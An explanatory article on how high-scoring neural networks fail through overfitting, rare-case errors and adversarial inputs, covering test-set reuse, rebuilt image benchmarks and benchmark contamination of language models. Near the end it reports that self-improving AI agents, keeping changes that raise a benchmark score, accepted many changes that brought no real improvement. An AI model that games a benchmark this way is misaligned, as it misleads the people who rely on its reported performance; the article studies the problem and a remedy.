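# Overfitting, Long-Tail Errors and Adversarial Vulnerability in Deep Neural Networks

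## Three ways a high-scoring network can fail

A deep neural network can score very well on a benchmark and still fail through overfitting, long-tail errors or adversarial vulnerability. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or images with known answers, which researchers use to compare models. A network overfits when it fits the examples used to train or select it so closely that it does worse on new examples of the same kind. Long-tail errors are mistakes on the many kinds of case that are each rare in the data but together common in use. A network is adversarially vulnerable if a small, deliberate change to an input can change its answer. Researchers developed most of the methods for measuring and repairing these failures on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. The definitions below therefore use images, but they carry over with few changes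 to language models and to multimodal models, which take in both text and pictures.

### Training, and what a test score estimates

A deep neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel as input and gives each category a score, and the category with the highest score is the answer. The operations use adjustable numbers called weights, and a network may have millions or billions of them.

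To set the weights, the training program runs a small batch of labelled images through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the correct labels. It then uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to reduce the average loss on the batch, and moves every weight a small step in that direction. After many thousands of these steps, all computed only from the training images, the average error on those images is low, often zero.

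Users, of course, care about the other images. Let $D$ stand for the source of the data, meaning the probability of meeting each image $x$ together with its correct label $y$, and let $f(x)$ be the network's answer. The quantity of interest is the error rate over everything the source can produce:

$$L_D(f) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[f(x) \neq y]$$

Nobody can compute this, because nobody has a formula for $D$. What one can compute is the error rate on a finite set $S$ of $n$ examples:

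$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} 1[f(x) \neq y]$$

where $1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. If the examples in $S$ are independent draws from $D$ and played no part in making $f$, each of them is like a toss of a coin that lands on "error" with probability $L_D(f)$, and the average of many tosses settles near that probability. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, put the 95% confidence interval for a test set of 10,000 images at one percentage point either way at most. (ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was for years the main benchmark for image classifiers.) The number of images that could possibly exist does not enter into the calculation, a point that matters further on.

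Both conditions are easy to break. Training examples are not independent of the network's weights, because training chose those weights to reduce errors on those examples. A held-out test set is independent at first, but loses some of its independence each time developers use its score to choose between models. And if the images in use come from a different source than the test images, the score is a sound estimate of performance on the test source, but not of performance in use.

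### The definitions side by side

| Failure | What to measure | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | $L_D(f) - L_S(f)$ | Error on new data of the same kind, minus error on the data $S$ that developers used to train or select the model |
| Long-tail errors | $L_g(f) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[f(x)\neq y \mid (x,y)\in g]$ | Error within a rare class or subgroup $g$ |
| Adversarial vulnerability | $L_{\varepsilon}(f) = E_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} 1[f(x+\delta)\neq y]\big]$ | Share of inputs for which some alteration $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ produces a wrong answer |

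In the last formula, each image has a small region around it containing every version of the image that an attacker may produce, such as all those in which no pixel has changed by more than $\varepsilon$. The maximum is 1 if the network is wrong anywhere in that region, and the expectation $E$ averages the result over the source. The region is part of the threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the network. Robust accuracy is $1 - L_{\varepsilon}(f)$, and clean accuracy, measured on unaltered inputs, is $1 - L_D(f)$.

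A low average error does not usefully limit any of these failures. For example, a program that overfits by storing every training image with its label, and guesses at random on all other images, would have an average error of zero on its training set $S$. With ten equally common categories, it would still be wrong on 90% of new images.

For a subgroup there is a limit, but a weak one. If the subgroup makes up a share $p_g$ of the data, its errors contribute $p_g L_g(f)$ to the total, so that

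$$L_g(f) \le \frac{L_D(f)}{p_g}$$

A network with a total error of 1% can misclassify every example in a subgroup that makes up 1% or less of the data. Long-tailed data contain many such subgroups. *Long-tailed Species Recognition in the NACTI Wildlife Dataset* (Liu and Burghardt, 2025) studies 3.7 million camera-trap photographs, more than half of which belong to a single class.

A low average loss $L_D(f)$ does not guarantee a low adversarial loss $L_{\varepsilon}(f)$. The attacker may leave an image unaltered, so $L_{\varepsilon}(f)$ is at least $L_D(f)$, but $L_D(f)$ gives no general upper bound on it. The source may practically never produce the altered images, in which case the network's answers on them have almost no effect on the average. A network could label every natural photograph correctly and still mislabel a nearly identical altered version of each one.

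### An invented classifier

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of road users into categories such as pedestrian, cyclist and lorry, and gets 9,900 of 10,000 test images right, an accuracy of 99.0%. The figures here are made up but plausible.

The test set includes 50 images of cyclists at night, and the classifier gets 30 of them wrong, so its accuracy on this subgroup is 40%. Fixing all 30 errors would raise overall accuracy only from 99.0% to 99.3%, a change that many would attribute to chance. Because the subgroup has only 50 images, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is wide, from about 26% to about 55%. This is too wide to rank two models but narrow enough to show that the classifier does poorly on these images.

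The developer next collects 10,000 fresh photographs by the same procedure, and accuracy on them is 96%. Chance does not explain a fall of three points with samples of this size. Whether overfitting explains it is harder to say, because the rise in error from the old test set $S$ to the new one $S'$ has several parts, which Recht and colleagues separate as follows (with the signs turned round here so that a rise counts as positive):

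$$L_{S'} - L_S = (L_D - L_S) + (L_{D'} - L_D) + (L_{S'} - L_{D'})$$

The term $L_D - L_S$ is the overfitting gap from the table, here for a test set that developers have used to select models. $L_{D'} - L_D$ is the effect of any difference between the old and new sources, which can remain even if the collector tried hard to avoid it, and $L_{S'} - L_{D'}$ is sampling error. The fresh score gives only the sum of these three terms. In a real case similar to the invented one, the best classifier that Recht and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten categories, fell from 98.4% to 95.5% accuracy on newly collected images. They attributed the drops across their models mainly to slightly harder images, not to years of tuning on the old test set.

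Finally, the developer lets an attack program change each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. For every one of the 9,900 images that the classifier got right, the program finds a change that makes the classifier mislabel it, so accuracy under attack is 0%. An attacker with this much power can always cause an error, but the 0% figure doesn't measure how often such an image would turn up by accident on a road.

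The same network thus has accuracies of 99%, 40%, 96% and 0%. All four are correct, but each measures something different, and none could have been worked out from the others. Training on more night-time photographs of cyclists might raise the 40% considerably and leave the 0% unchanged.

### Distribution shift and accidental cues

Writers often confuse distribution shift with these failures. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It is a property of the two data sources, and a given network may perform well or badly under it. Overfitting shows up on new data from the *same* source as the training data.

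A network can learn an accidental cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) calls a rule based on such a cue a shortcut, and illustrates it with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned their location and ignored their shape. The paper also describes a pneumonia detector that picked up a metal token which one hospital left on its X-ray scans. The detector could make a fair prediction from the token and how common pneumonia was at that hospital, while having learned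 little about pneumonia.

An overfitted rule fails on a held-out test set from the same source as the training data. A shortcut works on that test set because the cue it relies on is present there too, but it fails when the data comes from a different source and the cue no longer predicts the answer.

In practice these categories overlap, as camera traps show. A fixed camera photographs the same background for months, and one passing animal triggers a burst of nearly identical frames, so *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), on British wildlife, warns against splitting such images at random into training and test sets. If a model does well on a random split but badly at a new site, a developer could say that it overfitted to the frames from its own cameras, that it used the background as an accidental cue, or that the new site is a distribution shift. All three descriptions are accurate, and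 which one the developer prefers will depend mostly on what counts as "data of the same kind".

Rare cases and shift also overlap, because a shift may consist only of rare cases becoming more common. The invented classifier gets 99.3% of its images right outside the night-time cyclists and 40% among them. If those cyclists made up about 5.6% of the fresh photographs instead of 0.5%, overall accuracy would fall to 96% without any overfitting. Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as at least partly a product of shortcuts, since the tiny changes act on patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. They also describe an adversarial attack as a test on the worst possible shifted data for a particular model.

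The grouping into three is therefore a convenience. It sorts failures by how they are measured, which is useful to someone with a model and a test set, but it does not sort them by cause, and nobody has proved that the list is complete.

### Yuille and Liu's critique

The closest published list is in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, a short 2019 essay in The Gradient by Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu, computer vision researchers at Johns Hopkins University. It names three limitations: networks need a lot of annotated data; they do well on benchmarks but can fail badly on images from outside the dataset, including rare events; and they are oversensitive to changes in the image that would not fool a person. In one example, a detector's precision on a sofa ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the viewing angle. In another, pasting a guitar into a picture of a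 monkey in a jungle caused a network to misidentify the monkey as a human and the guitar as a bird.

Their list groups the problems differently. It includes the need for annotation, which is a difficulty in building a network more than a failure of a finished one. Rare events come under failure outside the dataset, whereas this section treats them separately. Oversensitivity covers both adversarial attacks and changes of context, such as the guitar. Overfitting has no separate entry. *Deep Nets* (Yuille and Liu, 2018), the longer paper behind the essay, has a slightly different list. It includes the confinement of each network to a single task as a restriction and places oversensitivity later, among the challenges.

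Yuille and Liu's central argument is that no dataset can cover more than a tiny fraction of possible images. A graphics program can draw a single object from 13 settings, including camera position, lighting and texture. If each setting can take 1,000 values, there are $1000^{13} = 10^{39}$ possible images, while a person sees roughly $10^9$ images a year. Scenes with several objects, which may partly hide one another, are more numerous still. A network that needs training examples similar to the cases it will meet must therefore sometimes fail, and a test on a random sample may miss the failures. Yuille and Liu attribute adversarial examples in part to the same problem, since any finite dataset leaves out infinitely many images very close to the training images. They make an exception for tasks in which context varies little, such as medical scans, where the pancreas is always near the duodenum.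 As remedies, they propose models that build scenes explicitly out of parts, and tests that target the worst case instead of the average.

The argument is weaker for average error, which ten thousand random images estimate just as well when there are $10^{39}$ possibilities as when there are a million, provided that one can draw at random from the images met in use. But with so many combinations, random sampling cannot check every rare one or be relied on to find the worst. For training, the argument depends on networks having to learn each combination as a whole. A model that handled the 13 settings separately would have only 13,000 values to learn. Yuille and Liu doubted that networks of their day could do this, but they called it an open issue.

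In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained a standard image network on artificial pictures with two labelled attributes, such as colour and shape, and held back some of the pairings. Accuracy was near 100% on pairings the network had seen and far lower on the others. With four times as many images of the same pairings, accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80% on the unseen ones. A wider variety of pairings did help, and when training covered over three quarters of them, accuracy on the unseen ones passed 90% on most of the datasets. The researchers also proved that if a network represents each pairing as the sum of one part for the colour and one for the shape, and those parts meet an independence condition, then two pairings for each colour and each shape are enough to get all the rest right.

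This supports Yuille and Liu's view that sheer size is futile, but goes against the view that ordinary networks cannot factor a scene at all. Covering three quarters of the combinations is feasible for two attributes but not for thirteen. Uselis and colleagues tested large pretrained models, including CLIP (trained on captioned images) and DINO (trained on unlabeled images), and found them above chance on new pairings but well short of perfect. Even LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images from the web, has few or no examples of many plausible pairings, such as "melted apple".

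Other parts of the critique are out of date. Models like CLIP and DINO have greatly reduced the need for hand-annotated training data, and a single multimodal model can now answer open questions about all sorts of pictures. Yuille and Liu also held that human vision beat machine vision on almost every task. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 people and a range of models on classifying photographs under six new and highly artificial distortions, and the best models matched or outperformed the best people. *LAION-C* also cautions that older tests of blur and noise no longer measure how models respond to the unfamiliar, because training sets from the web already contain blurred and noisy images. Some of the apparent progress on those tests may therefore come from training on similar images.

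Errors in simple perception accounted for 73% of current models' wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Models also still struggle with ordinary objects in unusual combinations, even without strange distortions. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) used a language model to rewrite plain captions into unusual but plausible ones, such as a dragonfly perched on a porcelain teacup. An image generator drew each scene, and a separate detector discarded any picture in which it could not find the object. Accuracy fell by about 45% in image classification and about 23% in answering questions about images. Sivakumar and colleagues kept building on the edits that gave a weaker model the most trouble, which is close to the worst-case testing that Yuille and Liu had asked for. The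 drops therefore measure how badly networks do on difficult combinations, but they don't measure how often a user would encounter one.

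## Testing whether a score holds on new data

A developer who has a model's training data can check for overfitting in three ways: compare the errors on training and test data, search for test examples that nearly repeat training examples, and score the model on a fresh test set collected by the original recipe. The comparison and the search are quick, but neither can detect overfitting to a test set that developers have used repeatedly to choose between models. (Outsiders rarely know the training data of a large language model, which may include the test questions themselves. This is contamination, and detecting it takes other methods.)

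### Checks that need no new data

A gap between training and test error is the textbook sign of overfitting, but it is hard to interpret for deep networks. Most of the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested got every training image right, so the gap was equal to their test error. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained networks on the CIFAR-10 test images, and every network reached 100% accuracy on them. A perfect training score is therefore compatible with almost any accuracy on new data. The gap is more useful for comparing two versions of a model. If longer training lowers the training error but raises the test error, the extra training has only fitted the training examples more closely. However, a large gap is no reason to distrust the test score if the test examples are independent of the model.

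Near-duplicates undermine that independence, because a network can get a test image right by having stored its twin. To find them in CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues had a program list the training images most similar to each test image, and then looked through the lists by eye. They counted two images as near-duplicates if both showed the same object in the same pose, even if the zoom, colours or position differed a little. About 800 of the 10,000 test images had such a twin, and most classifiers got 99 to 100% of these right. For a classifier with an overall accuracy of 93%, the accuracy $a$ on the remaining images follows from

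$$0.93 = 0.92\,a + 0.08 \times 1.00$$

which gives 92.4%. The duplicates had inflated its score by only 0.6 points. If half the test images had twins, as can happen with camera-trap bursts, the same 93% would conceal an accuracy of 86% on the rest.

### How reusing a test set inflates scores

Textbooks recommend dividing data into three parts: a training set, a validation set for comparing hyperparameters (settings the developer picks, such as the size of each training step), and a test set used only once, for the final score. Many researchers do not follow this advice. The ImageNet organisers withheld the official test labels, so researchers report scores on the validation set instead. Fregonara and colleagues list several well-known vision and language projects that used the same data to report scores and to choose settings or decide which version of a model to keep.

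How much harm this can do depends on how the developer chooses the models. For a single model chosen without sight of the test set, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, limits the chance that the test error on $n$ items is off by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$P\big(|L_S(f) - L_D(f)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With $k$ such models, the chance that at least one score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the separate chances, $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $d$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-d$, no score is off by more than

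$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/d)}{2n}}$$

For 10,000 test items and $d = 0.05$, the bound is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. It grows slowly with this kind of reuse because it depends on the number of models only through the logarithm.

The calculation counts $k$ models because only those $k$ could have received a score. If the developer uses earlier scores to choose each new model, many more could have. The first score can take any of $n+1$ values, and each might lead the developer to a different second model. That allows up to $(n+1)^2$ candidates for the third model and $(n+1)^{k-1}$ for the last. A guarantee has to cover all of them, because nobody knows in advance which ones the developer will choose. Replacing $k$ with $(n+1)^k$ in the formula gives an error of about 68 points for a thousand models and 10,000 items, which is too large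 to be useful.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that makes part of this theoretical risk real. The task is to label $n$ items 0 or 1, and the attacker knows nothing about them. The attacker submits $k$ random lists of labels, keeps those that score better than 50%, and then submits a final list with the majority answer of the kept lists for each item. Each kept list beats chance on these particular items by about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ on average, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 10,000 items and 1,000 random lists, the final score is about 57%, although the true accuracy is still 50%. This error of about 7 percentage points is three times what the formula allows for models fixed in advance. A developer who keeps every small change that raises the test score and drops every change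 that lowers it is doing something similar, although nobody does research by submitting random labels.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what participants in a competition can learn from their scores. The organiser fixes a margin $\eta$, say one percentage point. If a new model's test error is lower than the best so far by more than $\eta$, the Ladder reports the new error, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it reports the previous best again.

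Errors lie between 0 and 1, so the reported best can improve only about $1/\eta$ times, and every other submission gets a reply that reveals very little. This greatly reduces the number of possible reply histories, and therefore the number of models a participant could go on to submit. By counting these models, Blum and Hardt proved that the gap between the reported best error and the true best is very likely to be at most a constant multiple of $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, however participants choose their models. The number of submissions again enters only through a logarithm. The guarantee is loose for real tests, since the expression is already 0.12, or 12 percentage points, for 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions.

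The Ladder did much better than this in practice. Blum and Hardt ran a form of their attack on 4,000 random labels against a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin with a significance test, and the errors in the scores stayed about as small as chance allows. Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine-learning competitions, usually reported every score to five decimal places, and this method gave strongly inflated scores under the attack. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the two methods produced nearly the same ranking. Participants can weaken the Ladder's protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a sufficient test-set size that grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

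The Ladder gives no feedback on a model that fails to improve on the best so far. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a reusable holdout that gives feedback on every model, up to a limit. The developer can use the holdout set only through an algorithm, Thresholdout, which compares each model's accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the holdout set. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01 plus a little random noise, Thresholdout returns the training accuracy, so the developer learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with noise added. It stops responding after it has returned a fixed number of these noisy holdout accuracies.

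The noise makes the answers depend very little on any single held-out example, a property known as differential privacy, so the developer cannot learn the quirks of the holdout set. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. In this form, the method suits deep networks badly, because a network with 100% accuracy in training and 95% on new images would exceed the threshold every time and soon use up the budget. But the proof does not require the first estimate to come from the training set, so a developer can use a separate validation set instead.

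### The rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests

By 2019, researchers had been using the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets to choose models for almost a decade, without any protection against overfitting to them. Recht and colleagues collected new test sets to find out how much of the reported progress was real.

CIFAR-10's creators took its images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small images filed under keywords. Recht and colleagues identified the 25 most common keywords for each of the ten categories and drew new images from them in the same proportions. One author selected images using the instructions originally given to student labellers, and another checked the selection. The team removed near-duplicates and ran no classifier until the set of 2,000 images was complete. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for images from a similar period and asked at least ten paid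 online workers to judge each one. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who agree that it shows the named category. The new test has ten images for each of the 1,000 categories, chosen so that their selection frequencies match those of the old images.

Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Test | Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
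|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best in the study | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | Best in the study | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The models' ranking hardly changed, and the new accuracies lay close to a straight line when plotted against the old ones. Each point gained on the old test went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Later models therefore gained more on the new images than on the old ones, whereas they should have gained less if researchers had merely been tuning to the old images.

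A more accurate classifier can lose fewer points on new data without coping any better with change. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. If the new images are harder on average but just as varied in difficulty, every classifier's accuracy $\alpha$ falls by the same amount when converted to $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The seven CIFAR-10 classifiers in their main table, with original accuracies from 85.6% to 98.4%, all fall by between 0.42 and 0.47 on this scale. A fall of that size lowers accuracy by more than twelve points for a classifier at 86% but only about three for one at 98%, because the better classifier has fewer borderline images.

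Recht and colleagues tested several other explanations for the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. Chance could not account for drops of this size, and near-duplicates accounted for less than a percentage point. Searching for better hyperparameters raised one classifier's accuracy on the new images only from 85.3% to 85.8%. They also pooled the old training and test images, split them again in five ways and retrained three networks on each split. Accuracy on the held-out images matched or slightly exceeded the old test score, except in one split, where it was 0.1 points lower. This is good evidence against test-set reuse as the cause, since those images came from the original collection and had not served as a test before. Reshuffling also did not reveal the drop, so it is no substitute for testing on new data.

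It is still unclear why the new CIFAR-10 images are harder for classifiers. Nine graduate students labelled the images from each set that were hardest for classifiers, and they were no less accurate on the new ones. A network trained to tell old images from new was right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.

### The dispute over ImageNet

For ImageNet, selection frequency, the share of workers who judged that an image matched its label, gave a way to measure difficulty. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same pool of photographs. On one, limited to images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, average accuracy was 3 points below that on the original test set, instead of 12. On the other, made of the images with the highest frequencies, it was 2 points above. All three new sets had correct labels, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points across them.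 This shows that the classifiers are sensitive to how a dataset is cleaned, but it does not explain why accuracy fell 12 points on the set whose selection frequencies matched the original's.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argued that the new images from Flickr did not really match ImageNet's in selection frequency, the share of annotators who say an image fits its label. Ten or so votes give only a rough measure of that frequency. The Flickr pool contained many more doubtful images than ImageNet, which its makers had already filtered, so a Flickr image with a high measured frequency was more likely to have got it by chance. The paper compares this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile that always lands heads. If every coin is tossed ten times, a few of the fair ones will show ten heads and look identical to the rigged coins,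 though new tosses would reveal the difference.

The fault is closely related to test-set reuse, since Recht and colleagues had used the same noisy votes both to select the images and to confirm the match. Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new votes, from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new, whereas the new images had scored slightly higher in the earlier votes. Reweighting the new images to match the old ones cut the average fall in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. A statistical model that allowed for the little noise left in 40 votes reduced the fall to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the original matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the fall grew from 12 points to 14, which also suggests that noisy votes had enlarged it.

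The correction also weakens one of the arguments against overfitting. After the correction, each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.01 points (±0.09) on the new one, so later models no longer had a clear extra advantage. But they still kept all of their gains, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that years of tuning had overfitted models to the old images. The two teams agree that harder images caused most of the drop in scores, but disagree about how those images got into the new test.

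Nobody has fully explained the remaining 3.6 points. They may come from other differences between the collections or partly from reuse, and Engstrom and colleagues could not separate the two without more images from the original source. Recht and colleagues also concede that reuse could have lowered every model's accuracy on the new data by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking and the slope unchanged. They advise the makers of future benchmarks to hide part of the original data for several years, so that it can later be used to test for overfitting without having to reproduce the collection process. Adversarial examples can also provide some evidence of overfitting where no spare data exist. A developer who has to rebuild a test should mix old and new items when asking people to judge them, and check that the two sets match using votes that were not used to select the items.

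### Kaggle competitions and deliberate tuning

Kaggle divides the test set of a competition in two. Participants see their scores on one part throughout, but are ranked at the end on the other, which is hidden until then. If the division is random, both parts come from the same source, and any systematic difference between the scores is due to overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two sets of scores across 120 competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting".

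The Kaggle evidence covers many more kinds of data and model than the two rebuilt image tests, and it avoids their main weakness. But Kaggle limits how often participants may submit, and participants know that a hidden test will decide the prize, so they have reason not to chase small gains on the visible one. Researchers who publish scores on a public benchmark have no submission limit and no hidden final test to restrain them.

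Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of openly tuning on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of hyperparameters for a network design, then compared the combination that did best on validation data with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the average test score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a language task with fewer than 2,800 examples in all. This fits the formula, in which the possible error shrinks as the test set grows.

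When all eight designs were tuned on the test set, their ranking stayed the same on three of the five benchmarks. On each of the other two, one neighbouring pair swapped places, but the best design stayed the same on all five. In 18 of the 40 cases (eight designs on five benchmarks), tuning only one design on the test set moved it ahead of a rival that it had trailed in a fair comparison. Someone choosing between published models should therefore check whether their developers all used the test set in the same way.

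These experiments cover only the mild form of reuse. Random search chooses its 30 combinations without using any scores, so the guarantee for models fixed in advance still applies. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a person or program that learns from each result could do more damage.

### Why reuse did so little harm, and whether that will last

Researchers have offered several explanations for why reusing test sets has caused less overfitting than theory suggested it could. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers unintentionally follow something like the Ladder algorithm if they use the test set only to check whether a new model is well ahead of the best so far. Recht and colleagues add that standard training methods may produce only a limited range of models. The CIFAR-10 networks made many of the same mistakes, and when two models fail on the same images, one has fewer chances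 to beat the other by luck.

Another explanation depends on how short a model's description can be. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a study of AI agents that do machine-learning research, reviews a proposal by Arora and Zhang to count the information needed to describe a model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. If 100 bits are enough, there are at most $2^{100}$ such models, and the formula limits the error in the score to 6 points on 10,000 items, however the developer found the model. The paper also cites work showing that a reused test set is harder to overfit when there are many categories, which may have helped ImageNet, which has a thousand.

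In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the Ladder, the reusable holdout and the Kaggle study, accepts many of the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including that test scores can give a distorted picture of what models can do. But he considers the ranking of models, more than their individual scores, the main scientific product of benchmarks. The rebuilt tests fit this view well. They supported a decade of choices between image classifiers, but the model with the best ImageNet score dropped from 83% accuracy to 72% on photographs gathered in almost the same way.

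Two results from 2026 suggest that reusing test sets may become less safe. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) considers benchmarks that score models on several criteria and report the best result so far for any weighting of them. With a fixed number of criteria, the required test size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, as before. But if the number of criteria grows even as slowly as that logarithm, the required test size can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. For a million submissions, ignoring constants, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000. The explanation based on the Ladder therefore does not extend to benchmarks with many criteria.

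The other result concerns AI agents that improve themselves by proposing changes and keeping those that raise a benchmark score. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) found that common rules for deciding which changes to keep did overfit the benchmark. Even with 10,000 test items, one rule accepted 71 changes that brought no real improvement. A much stricter rule, tested with 2,000 items, accepted only 1.3 changes per run and achieved a true gain of 2.35 points. The paper's proposed method, REUSE, gained 7.02 points, with no detectable difference between its benchmark scores and its true performance. Such agents can make far more attempts than a research group, and they choose each one based on earlier scores, a case the simple guarantee does not cover.

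## Testing whether a language model has already seen the test

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. If that text includes benchmark questions or answers, the model may answer from memory, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions of the same kind. Unlike test-set reuse, this contamination can inflate a model's score the first time anyone tests it.

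### How test items get into training data

Developers of large models collect nearly all the text they can find, and nobody can check trillions of tokens for test questions by reading them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets, so a developer who leaves out the original file can still collect a copy. Test items can also arrive through distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. Many developers try to filter out known benchmarks, but *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) notes that searching for matching strings misses paraphrases and translations. For some benchmarks, the answers were on the web before the test existed. SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, consists of 500 tasks built from bug reports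 in public Python projects, whose developers had already published the fixes.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two practices that people often treat as one. "Benchleaking" means that test items entered the training data. "Benchmaxxing" means that a developer trained towards a benchmark without its test items, for example by generating similar questions, practising its answer format or guessing what its grading program rewards. A right answer to a leaked item is weak evidence that the model could have found it unaided. Training on similar questions is harder to judge because it may teach a skill that is useful elsewhere, and the score is misleading only to the extent that the skill doesn't transfer. Both practices can produce high scores that fall when someone alters the tasks, so a fall does not show which one took place.

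### An experiment with known numbers of copies

Measuring how contamination affects a score requires knowing how much contamination there was. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) controlled the amount by training small language models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had from 34 million to 344 million parameters (weights). Each model then wrote out solutions, and a program checked the final answers.

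Models with 10 or fewer copies of the test in their training data did about as badly as models with none. Near 100 copies, scores jumped almost to the maximum. The researchers then tried two altered versions of the problems, one reworded with the same numbers and one with the same wording but different numbers. On both versions, models trained on up to 316 copies solved at most two problems in 5,000 (0.04%), so they had memorized the text of the solutions and learned practically no mathematics from it.

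Contamination affected the loss much earlier than the score. The loss here measures how improbable the model finds each token of the correct solutions, on average. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted it with the formula

$$\mathcal{L}(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation spent on training and $R$ the number of copies. The last term shrinks as computation grows, so $E(R)$ is the level that the loss would approach with unlimited training on the same kind of data. It was 3.594 without copies and 0.0347 with 316, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 3% and 97% for the next correct token. Almost every model that had trained on even one copy had a lower loss than the estimated limit for clean data. That limit is an extrapolation from small models, but the contrast is large: one copy was enough to change the loss, and it took about a hundred to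 change the score.

Sampling temperature also affected scores. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the model's most probable token, and at 1 it draws at random according to the model's probabilities. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on 10 copies or fewer, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. One wrong token can throw off the rest of a memorised solution. If each token has a 99% chance of being the memorised one, the model reproduces a 100-token solution exactly 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In the experiment, the same rise in temperature made the largest model, trained on 316 copies, lose about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400.

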